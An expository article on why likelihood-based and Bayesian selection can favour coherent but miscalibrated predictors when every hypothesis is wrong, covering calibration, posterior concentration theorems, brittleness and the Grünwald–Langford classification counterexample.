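# When likelihood-based selection favours internally coherent but miscalibrated predictors

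## Coherence, calibration and selection by likelihood

Much of statistics and machine learning consists of choosing among predictors by how much probability each one gave to the data. Updating by Bayes' rule does this, and so does training a neural network to minimise log loss (cross-entropy). If one candidate correctly describes the source of the data, then under mild conditions it is selected in the long run, and its probabilities match what happens. Usually no candidate does. Jewson (2026) remarks in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the statistical literature, that the assumptions behind Bayes' rule are almost never satisfied in practice. The selected predictor may then obey every rule of probability but give probabilities that are systematically wrong.

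### Choosing by likelihood

Suppose a forecaster considers only two accounts of a coin, one in which it lands heads half the time and one in which it lands heads 80% of the time. These accounts form the forecaster's hypothesis class, the set of predictors a learner can choose among or spread its belief over. Before the first toss, each account has a weight of one half, called its prior. The coin then lands heads, heads, tails, heads. The likelihood of an account is the probability of that exact run under the account, which is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 for the fair account and 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 for the biased one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one. The new weights, called the posterior, are 0.38 for the fair account and 0.62 for the biased one. Averaging the accounts' predictions with these weights gives the predictive mixture, in which the chance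 of heads on the next toss is about 0.69. Tempering, a proposed repair, raises the likelihood to some power before applying Bayes' rule.

Log loss scores the same accounts toss by toss. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a forecast of 0.5 costs 1 bit whatever happens, while a forecast of 0.8 costs 0.32 bits if the event occurs and 2.32 bits if it does not. Over the four tosses the fair account loses 4 bits and the biased account 3.29. Those totals are just −log₂ 0.0625 and −log₂ 0.1024, because a logarithm turns a product into a sum. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, give the general identity for any predictor p and any outcomes z₁, …, zₙ:

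Σᵢ −log p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) = −log p(z₁, …, zₙ)

The left side is the total log loss and the right side is minus the log-likelihood, so the predictor with the highest likelihood is always the one with the lowest total log loss.

Now let the coin in fact land heads 60% of the time. Neither account is right, and the hypothesis class is misspecified: it does not contain the distribution that generates the data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far off each account is. It is the expected extra log loss from predicting with a distribution Q when another distribution P generates the data:

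KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]

This comes to 0.03 bits per toss for the fair account and 0.15 for the biased one. The fair account is therefore the best available predictor, the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth (statisticians call it "pseudo-true"). Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) point out in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that the difference between two predictors' KL divergences equals the difference between their expected log losses, so both measures give the same ranking.

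Four tosses happened to favour the biased account. Over a hundred tosses, the gap of 0.12 bits a toss typically grows to about 12 bits, or odds of several thousand to one in favour of the fair account. From then on, the forecaster assigns a probability of about 0.5 to an event that happens 60% of the time, and more tosses only entrench the error. Jewson makes the general point that more data gradually remove the influence of a poor prior but generally do not correct misspecification.

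### Coherence and calibration

The coin forecaster was coherent throughout. A coherent predictor's probabilities obey the axioms of probability and change only by conditioning on observations. The traditional argument for coherence is that someone whose probabilities break the axioms will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

A predictor is calibrated on a stated distribution of cases if the events to which it assigns probability p happen in a fraction p of such cases. The coin forecaster is coherent but not calibrated, because it assigns probability 0.5 to an outcome whose frequency is 0.6.

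Calibration does not guarantee coherence either. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives the example of a predictor asked separately for the probability of an event and of its negation. For the event, it answers 0 or 1, equally often, and is always right. For the negation, it always answers one half. Each series of answers is calibrated, since the negation holds in half of all cases. But in any single case the two answers sum to 0.5 or 1.5, which is incoherent. Calibration guarantees coherence only on average. Here both mean answers are one half, so they sum to one.

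Any rule that outputs a probability distribution for the next outcome, given the outcomes so far, is coherent. Grünwald and Roos show that multiplying such a rule's successive predictions together always yields a proper probability distribution over whole sequences, and the rule's predictions are the conditional probabilities of that distribution. This holds however bad the predictions are, so a rule that gives heads a probability of 0.99 after every tail and 0.01 after every head is coherent. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) shows similarly that, for any finite run of outcomes and any run of forecasts, some single probability distribution, conditioned step by step, produces those forecasts and outcomes with positive probability. Selection by likelihood therefore does not favour coherence among properly normalised candidates, since they are all coherent and differ only in how they distribute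 probability.

The argument above covers only predictors that give one distribution over the outcomes on which they are scored. A system that answers separate questions can normalise each answer and still give inconsistent probabilities across questions. Kato cites an audit of a commercial decision model whose probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels, requested one at a time, summed to 1.14 on average.

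One reason to expect coherence to bring calibration is a theorem that Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must give probability one to being calibrated in the long run. This holds on any infinite selection of days, provided that the choice of each day does not depend on that day's outcome. Dawid also showed that the forecasts do become calibrated if the hypothesis class contains the true distribution, the prior covers the whole class, and the data suffice to identify the truth. If the class does not contain the true distribution, calibration is no longer guaranteed, but the forecaster remains certain of it. Both of the coin forecaster's accounts imply a long-run frequency of either 0.5 or 0.8, so the forecaster gave probability zero from the start to the 0.6 that occurs.

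Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, distinguishes coherence, which relates forecasts to the forecaster's own probability law, from calibration, which relates them to the law that generates the outcomes. The definition of coherence does not require the two laws to be the same. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, proves that for every forecasting rule, including Bayesian ones, the sequences on which it fails even a crude calibration test are typical in the topological sense. The proof uses sequences with long stretches in which it snows exactly on the days when the forecast probability of snow is below one half. This is far removed from applied statistics, and Belot grants that it poses no special problem for a pragmatic statistician. Belot is arguing against the idea that rationality requires certainty of one's own calibration.

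The definition of calibration also includes the phrase "on a stated distribution of cases", which matters because a forecaster can be calibrated on one distribution and miscalibrated on another. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes a place where it rains every other day and a forecaster who always says 50%. Over all days, this forecaster is calibrated, and so is a rival with a crystal ball who says 0% or 100% and is never wrong. But it never rains on the day after a rainy day, so the constant forecast of 50% is miscalibrated on those days, a selection of the kind that Dawid's theorem allows.

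### An overconfident forecaster who wins

A forecaster can thus be calibrated over all cases while knowing very little, which is how selection by likelihood can come to favour a less calibrated one. Suppose cases come in two equally common kinds that anyone can tell apart, and the event happens in 90% of cases of one kind and 10% of the other. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, use this set-up to show how much information a calibrated forecast can throw away. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since the event happens in half of all cases, and has a log loss of exactly 1 bit per case.

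Put beside that an overconfident forecaster who can tell the kinds apart but exaggerates, saying 0.99 for the common event and 0.01 for the rare one. The stated chances are wrong every time: 0.99 should be 0.9, and 0.01 should be 0.1. The expected loss is the same for both kinds:

−0.9 log₂ 0.99 − 0.1 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.01 + 0.66 ≈ 0.68 bits

That is 0.32 bits per case better than the constant forecaster. After a hundred cases, the likelihood ratio typically favours the miscalibrated forecaster by about five billion to one.

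Charpentier and Fernandes Machado write the expected log loss of any forecast as a sum of three non-negative parts, which shows where the 0.68 bits come from. The first, miscalibration, is the KL divergence between the stated probabilities and the frequencies that accompany them. The second, lost information, is the extra loss from grouping cases that the available facts would separate. The third is the uncertainty that remains given those facts, which in this example consist of the kind of case. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) had earlier separated calibration from information for forecasts over any finite set of outcomes. That result holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, including log loss.

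| Forecast | Miscalibration | Lost information | Unavoidable | Total (bits a case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Log loss penalises miscalibration by 0.21 bits here and ignoring the kinds by 0.53 bits, and selection depends on the total. A forecaster can exaggerate a long way before the ranking flips. One who says 0.999 and 0.001 has an expected loss of about 0.998 bits and still narrowly beats the constant forecaster, but much more extreme forecasts do worse. The result also depends on which forecasters are in the class, since one who said 0.9 and 0.1 would have beaten both.

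Whether a forecaster is calibrated depends on the cases as well as the forecasts. If the high-frequency kind grows to 80% of cases, the event happens 74% of the time overall, and the constant forecaster is no longer calibrated. If instead the frequencies within the two kinds change to 0.99 and 0.01, the overconfident forecaster becomes calibrated even though its forecasts stay the same.

Some of the experiments discussed later measure reliability, which is a weaker standard than calibration. A predictor is reliable if the average error implied by its stated probabilities equals the average error it makes. The overconfident forecaster is not reliable, because its stated probabilities imply an average loss of 0.08 bits per case and its actual average loss is 0.68 bits. But a predictor can be reliable without being calibrated. In the linear regressions that Grünwald and van Ommen study, a predictor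 that states a single noise variance is reliable if that variance equals its true mean squared error, even when the real noise is large for some inputs and absent for others.

### Three claims to keep apart

"Selection by likelihood can favour miscalibrated predictors" might mean any of three things, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

- (a) Selection by likelihood does not ensure calibration.
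- (b) It can favour a miscalibrated predictor over a calibrated but less informative one.
- (c) It can favour predictors that are worse than the best available one, even by expected log loss.

Claims (a) and (b) need only arithmetic. The coin example establishes (a), and the example with two kinds of case establishes (b). Neither claim depends on the class having only two candidates. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, fit a logistic regression, the standard S-shaped curve for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a number x. In their data the outcome is always no when x is below −1, always yes when x is above 1, and evenly split in between. A flat curve at 0.5 belongs to the class and is perfectly calibrated, but minimising log loss selects a sloped curve that is informative and badly miscalibrated.

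In these examples selection eventually picks the predictor with the lowest expected log loss in the class. Claim (c) is that selection can fail to do even this. It can fail by bad luck when there are few data, as when the biased account was ahead of the better one after four tosses. The stronger form of (c) is that the failure persists as the data keep growing. This cannot happen with two fixed accounts of a coin tossed independently, because average losses converge to their expected values and the better account eventually stays ahead. That argument does not extend so easily to a large or infinite class, because at every sample size some new bad candidate may happen to fit the data. Grünwald and van Ommen describe it as "folk wisdom" that Bayesian updating with a wrong model ends up near the best available predictor, and they report regression simulations in which it does not. Establishing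 whether and when (c) holds requires theorems, constructed counterexamples and experiments.

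## Theorems on where a posterior settles when every hypothesis is wrong

Whether the stronger form of claim (c) holds depends on where the posterior settles as data accumulate. In infinite classes, the conditions that make the posterior settle on the best available predictor are harder to meet when the truth lies outside the class.

### Finite classes and the two-coin example

Suppose a distribution P generates the outcomes independently, and the class consists of finitely many predictors, each with a positive prior weight. Call the best available predictor p*, and assume for now that no other member ties with it. Bayes' rule gives the odds of any rival p against p*:

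log (posterior odds) = log (prior odds) + Σᵢ log [p(zᵢ)/p*(zᵢ)]

The prior contributes one fixed term, while the sum gains a term with every observation. By the law of large numbers, the average of those terms approaches its expected value, KL(P‖p*) − KL(P‖p), which is negative because p* has the smallest divergence. If the two divergences differ by Δ, the rival's odds shrink roughly like e^(−nΔ). With finitely many rivals, all their odds shrink to zero, so the posterior weight of p* tends to one. The derivation does not require P to be in the class. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) extends the idea to dependent outcomes, where each hypothesis's likelihood relative to the truth falls exponentially at a rate equal to its long-run KL divergence per observation.

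Now take a forecaster who considers only two coins, one with a heads probability of 0.2 and one with 0.8, and gives them equal priors. A head is four times as likely under the second coin and a tail four times as likely under the first. Each head therefore adds 2 bits to the log odds for 0.8, and each tail removes 2:

log₂ (odds for 0.8) = 2 (heads − tails)

If the true probability is 0.6, the log odds grow by 0.4 bits a toss on average. After a hundred tosses they have typically grown by 40 bits, to odds of about a trillion to one. The forecaster then gives a probability of 0.8 to an event that happens 60% of the time.

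If the true probability is 0.5, the two coins are equally far from the truth and the log odds have no tendency to rise or fall, but chance can still make the forecaster nearly certain of one coin. For example, 55 heads in 100 tosses give 0.8 a lead of 20 bits, or odds of about a million to one. With a fair coin, a lead at least that large, in one direction or the other, is present after 100 tosses in 37% of runs and after 10,000 tosses in 93%. The counts of heads and tails also keep returning to equality however long the tossing continues, so the forecaster swings between near-certainty of one false hypothesis and near-certainty of the other.

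Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, analyses the same case with coins of 0.45 and 0.55, much closer to the truth. The log odds typically grow like the square root of the number of tosses, so the posterior still becomes nearly certain, but after more tosses. Giordano traces this to the factor n that multiplies the average difference in log-likelihood. The same factor lets Bayesian updating pick the better of two hypotheses that differ only slightly, so it is hard to see how to remove the false certainty without losing that ability.

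The effect also occurs when each hypothesis covers a range of values. Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, considers a fair coin and a forecaster who is sure that the coin is biased by more than some amount c, but not in which direction. The forecaster spreads belief evenly over the possible biases within each direction. Autzen proves that the posterior probability of a bias towards heads tends to 0 or to 1, each with probability one half. Autzen thinks it should tend to one half, since neither false hypothesis is nearer the truth. When one range is nearer the truth, the posterior concentrates on that range, as in the finite case. Exact ties are rare, but near-ties behave like ties until there are enough data to reveal the difference, and biologists encounter near-ties when comparing evolutionary trees.

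### Infinite classes

The general result is due to Berk, who proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set he called the asymptotic carrier. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this set as the hypotheses in the prior's support with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The set may contain several hypotheses, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges to a fixed distribution over them. This can happen with two biased-coin hypotheses when the true coin is fair. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), Berk gave conditions for the posterior to converge to a single point. For exponential families, which include the normal and binomial distributions, it does so under mild assumptions.

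Berk's theorem does not say how fast the posterior gathers. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a theorem that gives a rate and covers classes too rich for a finite list of parameters. It has two main conditions, stated for a radius εₙ that shrinks as the sample size n grows:

- **Prior mass.** The prior gives a weight of at least e^(−Lnεₙ²), for some constant L, to predictors whose expected log loss is within εₙ² of the best. (The squared difference in log loss must also be small on average.)
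- **Entropy.** At every distance ε greater than εₙ, at most e^(nεₙ²) sets suffice to cover the predictors between ε and 2ε away from p*. Each set must be closed under mixing, and the data must be able to rule it out at an exponential rate.

The total posterior weight of predictors further than a fixed multiple of εₙ from p* then tends to zero. That weight is the distant predictors' total likelihood divided by the whole class's total likelihood. The prior-mass condition keeps the denominator from becoming too small. The entropy condition limits the number of sets of distant predictors, so their individually shrinking contributions cannot add up to something large.

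### Why a missing truth makes convergence harder

The difficulty is that some candidates fit well by luck. Suppose first that the class contains the truth, so that p* = P. The expected likelihood ratio of any rival p to P is then Σ P(z) × p(z)/P(z), which is at most 1. The same bound holds over n outcomes and for any average of rivals. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the average likelihood of the rivals reaches k times the likelihood of the truth is at most 1/k, however many rivals the average includes.

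This protection can disappear when the truth is missing. In the two-coin example with a true probability of 0.6, the better coin is 0.8, and the expected likelihood ratio of the worse coin against it is

0.6 × (0.2/0.8) + 0.4 × (0.8/0.2) = 0.15 + 1.6 = 1.75

Over n tosses the expected ratio grows like 1.75ⁿ, even though the typical ratio shrinks like 2^(−0.4n). Rare runs with many tails account for the difference. One such rival does no lasting harm, but infinitely many can, because each may fit different data well by chance.

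Kleijn and van der Vaart bound the chance that a worse rival beats p* by luck. They raise the likelihood ratio of the rival to p* to a power α between 0 and 1, then average it under the truth. If the average for one observation is below 1, the average for n observations shrinks exponentially with n. When the truth is in the class, α = ½ always works. In the two-coin example, where it is not, α = ½ gives an average of 1.1, but α = ¼ gives 0.99. A small enough α works for any single rival that is worse than p*, but the theorem requires one α that works for a whole covering set, including every mixture of its members, which is why they count covering sets in an unusual way.

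Two properties of the class usually restore convergence. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives simpler proofs for both. One is compactness, which means roughly that for any tolerance, finitely many members come within that tolerance of all the others. A single α then works everywhere, and the argument becomes much like the finite case. The prior only needs to give positive weight to the predictors whose expected log loss is close to the best.

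The other is convexity, which means that any blend of members is itself a member. In such a class, no member's expected likelihood ratio against p* can exceed 1. If one did, blending a little of it into p* would lower the expected log loss, and p* would not be the best member. Ramamoorthi and colleagues show that positive prior weight near p* is then enough for weak convergence, meaning that averages of well-behaved quantities converge. A classical theorem of Schwartz requires essentially the same condition on the prior when the class contains the truth.

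Adding every mixture of the two coins to the hypothesis class gives it all coins with biases between 0.2 and 0.8, including the true 0.6. The 0.6 mixture must itself be a hypothesis, because the forecaster's predictive mixture cannot replace it. The weights in the predictive mixture change with the data and here end up almost entirely on one coin.

Many ordinary classes are not closed under mixing. A mixture of two different bell curves, for example, is not a bell curve. Outside the favourable cases, positive prior weight near p* does not guarantee that the posterior concentrates there. Ramamoorthi and colleagues give one example in which the prior has this weight but no support around p* under another standard measure of distance. In their second example, the prior has both kinds of support and the posterior still fails to concentrate. Grünwald and van Ommen stress that the known conditions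 for convergence are much stronger than those for a class that contains the truth, and constructed classification and regression problems show that convergence can fail.

Some common modelling errors are harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that Bayesian regression can recover the correct curve even if it wrongly assumes normally distributed noise. Ramamoorthi and colleagues prove a version of this result that assumes the true noise has the same distribution at every input. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression simulations violate that assumption because their noise differs between inputs.

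Even when the posterior converges, the best available predictor may be very wrong about particular events. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, point out that a posterior over normal distributions settles on the one with the true mean and variance, which gives an outcome at least six standard deviations from the mean a probability of about two in a billion. Other distributions with the same mean and variance give that outcome a probability of up to 1 in 36, about 14 million times as much. They acknowledge that a modest sample would expose such an extreme case. A distribution with a normal-looking middle and moderately heavy tails could go undetected for much longer.

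### The right centre and the wrong width

A posterior also describes the forecaster's uncertainty about the parameter. For smooth classes with finitely many parameters, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior becomes approximately normal and centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, which approaches θ*, the parameter of the best available predictor. However, the posterior's width can misstate the uncertainty about θ*.

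Two matrices determine what happens. V is the curvature of the KL divergence at θ*, and measures how sharply expected log loss rises as the parameter moves away. J is the covariance, under the true distribution, of the slope of the log-likelihood for one observation. With n observations:

posterior covariance ≈ V⁻¹/n

actual covariance of the estimate ≈ V⁻¹ J V⁻¹/n

Statisticians call the second covariance the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. If the class contains the truth, J equals V and the two formulas agree. Otherwise they usually differ, and a 95% credible interval (one with 95% posterior probability) need not contain θ* in 95% of repeated samples.

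Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a class of normal distributions that all have variance 1, when the true variance is σ². Here V = 1 and J = σ², so the posterior's standard deviation is 1/√n while the estimate's is σ/√n. If σ = 2 and there are 100 observations, the 95% credible interval extends 0.196 on either side of the estimate, whose standard deviation is 0.2, so the interval contains the true mean in only 67% of samples. If σ = 0.5, the interval is too wide and contains the mean in 99.99% of samples. More data shrink the interval but leave these percentages unchanged.

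The forecasts are also too narrow. When σ = 2, the forecaster's 95% range for the next outcome contains it about 67% of the time, even after the mean is known almost exactly. In this one-parameter example, raising the likelihood to the power 1/σ² would correct the credible interval but not the range for the next outcome, because every hypothesis would still assume a variance of 1. With several parameters, as Jewson notes, a single exponent cannot in general correct the widths of all the credible intervals.

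### A guarantee for log loss

The predictive mixture has one guarantee that does not depend on convergence. The probability it gives a whole sequence is the prior-weighted average of the probabilities given by its hypotheses. That average is at least w* times the probability under p*, where w* is the prior weight of p*. Taking minus logarithms:

total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of p* + log (1/w*)

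This holds for every sequence, whatever generates it. In a continuous class, a single predictor usually has zero prior weight, so a bound due to the statistician Andrew Barron uses the weight of a neighbourhood instead. Let W be the prior weight of all predictors whose expected log loss is within ε of the best. Over n outcomes, the mixture's expected total log loss exceeds that of p* by at most nε + log(1/W). If W is positive for every ε > 0, the excess per outcome falls to zero as n grows.

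Barron's bound narrows claim (c). The mixture's average log loss cannot stay above that of the best available predictor. Any lasting failure of that kind must lie in the individual hypotheses that carry the posterior weight, or in a procedure that picks just one of them.

The bound does not guarantee calibration, because it compares the mixture only with members of the class, which may all predict poorly. In the two-coin example, the mixture can lose at most 1 bit more than the better coin over any number of tosses. Suppose 60 of 100 tosses land heads. The 0.8 coin loses 112.2 bits and the mixture loses 113.2, so the bound holds, but predicting 0.5 every time would have lost only 100.

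The bound also allows the mixture to do much *better* than p* in log loss, which can be a problem because a guarantee about log loss does not carry over to other losses. Before the first toss, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5, so it loses 1 bit on that toss. If the true probability is 0.6, the better coin loses 1.12 bits on average. Two bad hypotheses with opposite errors can thus predict well together. In this example the advantage fades as the posterior settles on one coin, but in a richer class the posterior can remain spread over bad hypotheses whose errors offset one another. Grünwald and van Ommen call the resulting unusually low log loss hypercompression, and argue that it makes their mixtures predict badly by squared error.

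### Small changes to the hypotheses

All these results take the hypothesis class and the prior as fixed. Owhadi and colleagues ask how far the conclusions could move if those assumptions changed very slightly. They find that Bayesian conclusions are robust when the data have finitely many possible outcomes, as with coin tosses, but can be "brittle" when the data are continuous, meaning that very slight changes in the assumptions can alter them greatly.

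Their first theorem applies to any model in which very small regions have very small probability, as is true of most standard models. The size of a change to the model is the largest difference it makes to the probability of any event. However small the permitted change, if the instruments record the data finely enough, some model within that limit leads to a posterior estimate as high as any value the original prior allowed, and another leads to an estimate as low as any. This holds for any number of observations.

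An example with a single observation, at ½, shows the mechanism. The original model is a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with a parameter θ, and it puts the posterior estimate of the mean at ½. The altered model differs only in a narrow gap around ½, where the density of every member with θ below 0.999 is reduced by a factor of a billion. The gap is so narrow that the probability of any event hardly changes. But the observation falls inside it, so the posterior concentrates on the members without the gap, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. This can happen because likelihood depends on the density exactly where the data fall, and two models can differ greatly there while giving every event nearly the same probability.

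The second theorem concerns someone who specifies the prior only through finitely many features, such as a distribution for the first few moments. Under weak conditions, the priors that fit this specification give posterior estimates that cover the entire possible range. This can require extremely precise measurements. For one observation between 0 and 1, a formula gives the precision at which some permitted prior is guaranteed to raise the estimated mean from 0.5 to at least 0.9. The measurement must be accurate to about one part in a million if one moment is specified, and to about 10⁻²³ if five are. Brittleness may set in at lower precision than the formula requires, but the formula alone gives little reason to worry about real measurements.

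One objection is that these worst cases are built around the observed data, so anyone choosing a prior beforehand would choose one of them only by accident. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst-case priors always depend on the data in this kind of sensitivity analysis, and that rejecting them for it would mean rejecting the whole analysis. They also accept that such bounds are not the only measure of robustness. Their reply defends the method, but it does not show that priors chosen in advance behave this way.

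They also consider the objection that the worst cases are unrealistic because they make the observed data nearly impossible. To test it, they require every hypothesis to give each observation a probability within a factor γ of a reference value. In their example, the highest possible prior estimate is 0.5, and the highest possible posterior estimate after n observations is 1/(1 + γ^(−2n)). With γ = 1.1, that is 0.87 after 10 observations and 0.99 after 25. If γ = 1, all hypotheses explain the data equally well, so nothing can be learned and the conclusions are stable. This is the stronger of their replies because it does not rely on gaps in the density.

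Sensitivity to small changes can also help. Owhadi and colleagues note that moving a tiny share of the prior onto the truth can make a posterior converge to the truth when it otherwise never would. Suppose the two-coin forecaster adds a third coin with the true heads probability of 0.6 and a prior of one in a million. The third coin gains 0.15 bits per toss on the 0.8 coin and typically overtakes it after about 125 tosses.

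## A proof that Bayesian selection can keep choosing bad classifiers

The convergence theorems guarantee little for infinite hypothesis classes that do not contain the true distribution and are not closed under mixing. In *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford (2007) constructed such a class, in which selection by posterior weight keeps choosing bad predictors no matter how much data arrives. They proved this, the stronger form of claim (c), for a standard way of turning classifiers into probability models.

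### From classifiers to probabilities

A classifier here is a rule that takes an input and answers 0 or 1, with no probability attached. Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so Grünwald and Langford give each classifier a single error rate θ. The resulting model assigns probability 1 − θ to the label that the classifier predicts and θ to the other label, whatever the input. If the classifier makes k errors on m examples, the likelihood is

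θᵏ (1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

This is highest when θ equals k/m, the observed error rate. The log loss is then m H(k/m) bits, where H is the binary entropy:

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

A classifier becomes a probabilistic predictor when it is given an assumed error rate θ. With θ set correctly, a classifier that errs on 20% of the examples has a log loss of 0.72 bits per example, and one that never errs has a log loss of zero. Fewer errors mean a higher likelihood, so as long as the most accurate classifier beats guessing, the best available predictor is that classifier with θ set to its true error rate. This predictor is also reliable, because its predicted error rate matches its actual one.

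The same selection rule appears in the literature on minimum description length (MDL), the principle of preferring whatever hypothesis allows the shortest description of the data. For a classifier c with prior weight P(c), the description length is

log₂ [1/P(c)] + log₂ (number of ways to choose k examples out of m)

The proof is easiest to follow in bits. A classifier's description length is the number of bits needed to name it plus the number needed to say which labels it gets wrong. If it gets k of m labels wrong, the second term is close to m H(k/m), where H is the binary entropy, so the classifier with the shortest description is nearly the same as the one with the largest posterior weight.

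### The learning problem

Each input is an infinite sequence of binary features, and each classifier predicts the label using the value of one feature. A fair coin decides the label. The good classifier's feature matches the label 80% of the time, so its error rate is 20%.

There are infinitely many other classifiers, all of them bad. Suppose each should err 35% of the time. The construction then makes 70% of examples "hard" and the other 30% "easy". Every bad classifier is right on the easy examples. On a hard example, each bad classifier's feature is an independent coin toss, so the classifier is wrong half the time.

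The good classifier can have any positive prior weight. The weights of the bad ones must fall slowly enough down the list that identifying the k-th takes little more than log₂ k bits. In one suitable prior, the bad classifiers are in groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the a-th group has a total weight proportional to 1/(a(a + 1)), split equally among its members. Priors like this are common when there is no natural reason to favour one hypothesis over another.

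### Why a bad classifier wins

About 0.7m of the m examples are hard. Any particular bad classifier gets all the hard ones right with probability about 2^(−0.7m), but the list of bad classifiers is endless, and one among roughly the first 2^(0.7m) typically fits every example perfectly. The proof searches a slightly longer list to make this nearly certain. Specifying that classifier takes about 0.70m bits, and no bits are needed to correct errors because it makes none on these examples.

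| Classifier | Bits per example to name it | Bits per example for its errors | Total | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The good one | about 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 20% |
| A bad one fixed in advance | about 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 35% |
| The luckiest bad one | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 35% |

The margin is only 0.022 bits per example, but it adds up. With 1,000 examples the expected lead is 22 bits, which chance and some smaller terms can cancel. With 100,000 examples the code length is about 70,000 bits for the lucky classifier and about 72,200 for the good one. Chance changes that difference by a few hundred bits, so Bayesian selection almost always chooses the bad classifier, with posterior odds of around 2^2,200 to one.

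The winner's estimated error rate is also far too low. If the prior on θ was uniform, making no errors in 100,000 examples gives an estimate of about one in 100,000, but the winner misclassifies 35% of new examples. Each of these errors adds almost 17 bits of log loss, so the expected loss is about 5.8 bits per example, compared with 0.72 for the good classifier and 1 for tossing a coin. More data increase the loss, because each new winner has a longer perfect record and therefore a lower estimated error rate.

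The selected bad classifier keeps changing. The current one soon gets a hard example wrong, and recording that error takes about 17 bits. Naming the next classifier on the list that fits all the data usually takes only a bit or two more than naming the current one, so it is selected instead. Any given bad classifier eventually shows its 35% error rate and scores worse than the good one, as the finite-class argument predicts. But at every sample size, some other bad classifier has fit all the data so far by chance.

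If the good classifier's model were true, the Markov bound given earlier would limit the probability of a 0.022m-bit lead to about 2^(−0.022m). Here the model is false, and a lead of that size is typical.

### How large the gap can be

The theorem applies to any best error rate μ between 0 and ½. For every μ′ from μ up to (but not including) H(μ)/2, there is a learning problem in which, for all large m, the classifier with the most posterior weight has error rate μ′ with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−2√m). The gap between μ and H(μ)/2 is widest at μ = 0.2, where H(μ)/2 is 0.361, so the selected classifier's error rate can exceed the best by almost 0.161.

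The predictive mixture is harder to analyse because voting can cancel mistakes that classifiers make independently. In the 2004 version, Grünwald and Langford stated the same gap for the mixture as for the single selected classifier. Marcus Hutter then found an error in the theorem, and the 2007 version proves a smaller gap with a modified problem. In the modified problem, 40% of examples are hard, and every classifier guesses on these, including the good one. On a small share of the easy examples, all the bad classifiers make the same mistake, so voting cannot correct it. Finding a bad classifier that guessed every hard example correctly takes 0.4 bits per example. That leaves 0.32 of the good classifier's 0.72 bits for shared mistakes, enough for an error rate of 5.9%. The mixture's error rate can then stay near 25.9% when the best classifier's is 20%. Grünwald and Langford strongly suspect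 that the full gap of 0.161 is also possible for the mixture, but they have not proved it.

They also prove an upper limit on the mixture's error rate. Whenever the mixture predicts the wrong label, it gave the right label a probability of at most one half, so its log loss on that example is at least 1 bit. Its total log loss can exceed the good classifier's by only a small amount, so in the long run its error rate is at most H(μ). At μ = 0.2 this limit is 0.72, which is worse than guessing. The limit drops below one half only when the best classifier errs less than 11% of the time.

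The mixture thus keeps its guarantee on log loss but classifies worse than one of the classifiers it combines. The single selected classifier does badly on both log loss and classification.

### A rule that avoids the trap

A different rule, given the same prior and the same data, converges to the best error rate for any source of independent examples. It picks the classifier that minimises

k/m + √[(ln (1/P(c)) + ln m) / 2m]

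This expression comes from a theorem called the Occam's razor bound. With high probability, it is an upper limit on the true error rate of every classifier in the class at once. In the case with 100,000 examples, the lucky bad classifier makes no training errors, but its penalty for a long name is 0.49. If the good classifier has a prior weight of one half, it scores 0.20 plus a penalty of 0.008, so it wins easily.

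The two rules account for luck differently. Bayes' rule gives a bit needed to name a classifier the same weight as a bit needed to encode its errors, which is right if one of the models is true. The Occam rule assumes no noise model. Its penalty allows for how far the training error of a classifier with that prior weight might fall below its true error by chance. A search through 2^70,000 candidates can easily find a classifier that makes no training errors despite a true error rate of 35%, and the penalty is large enough to cover that. The rule provides a bound on the chosen classifier's error rate but no probabilities for individual cases.

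### Objections to the construction

Several people told Grünwald and Langford that the learning problem was unnatural. The two agree that nobody is likely to meet it in practice, but reply that related effects may occur in more ordinary settings, and that they wanted to show the need for research on which kinds of misspecification are harmful. That seems fair, since the counterexample refutes the general claim that Bayesian selection finds the best available predictor but doesn't show how often selection fails.

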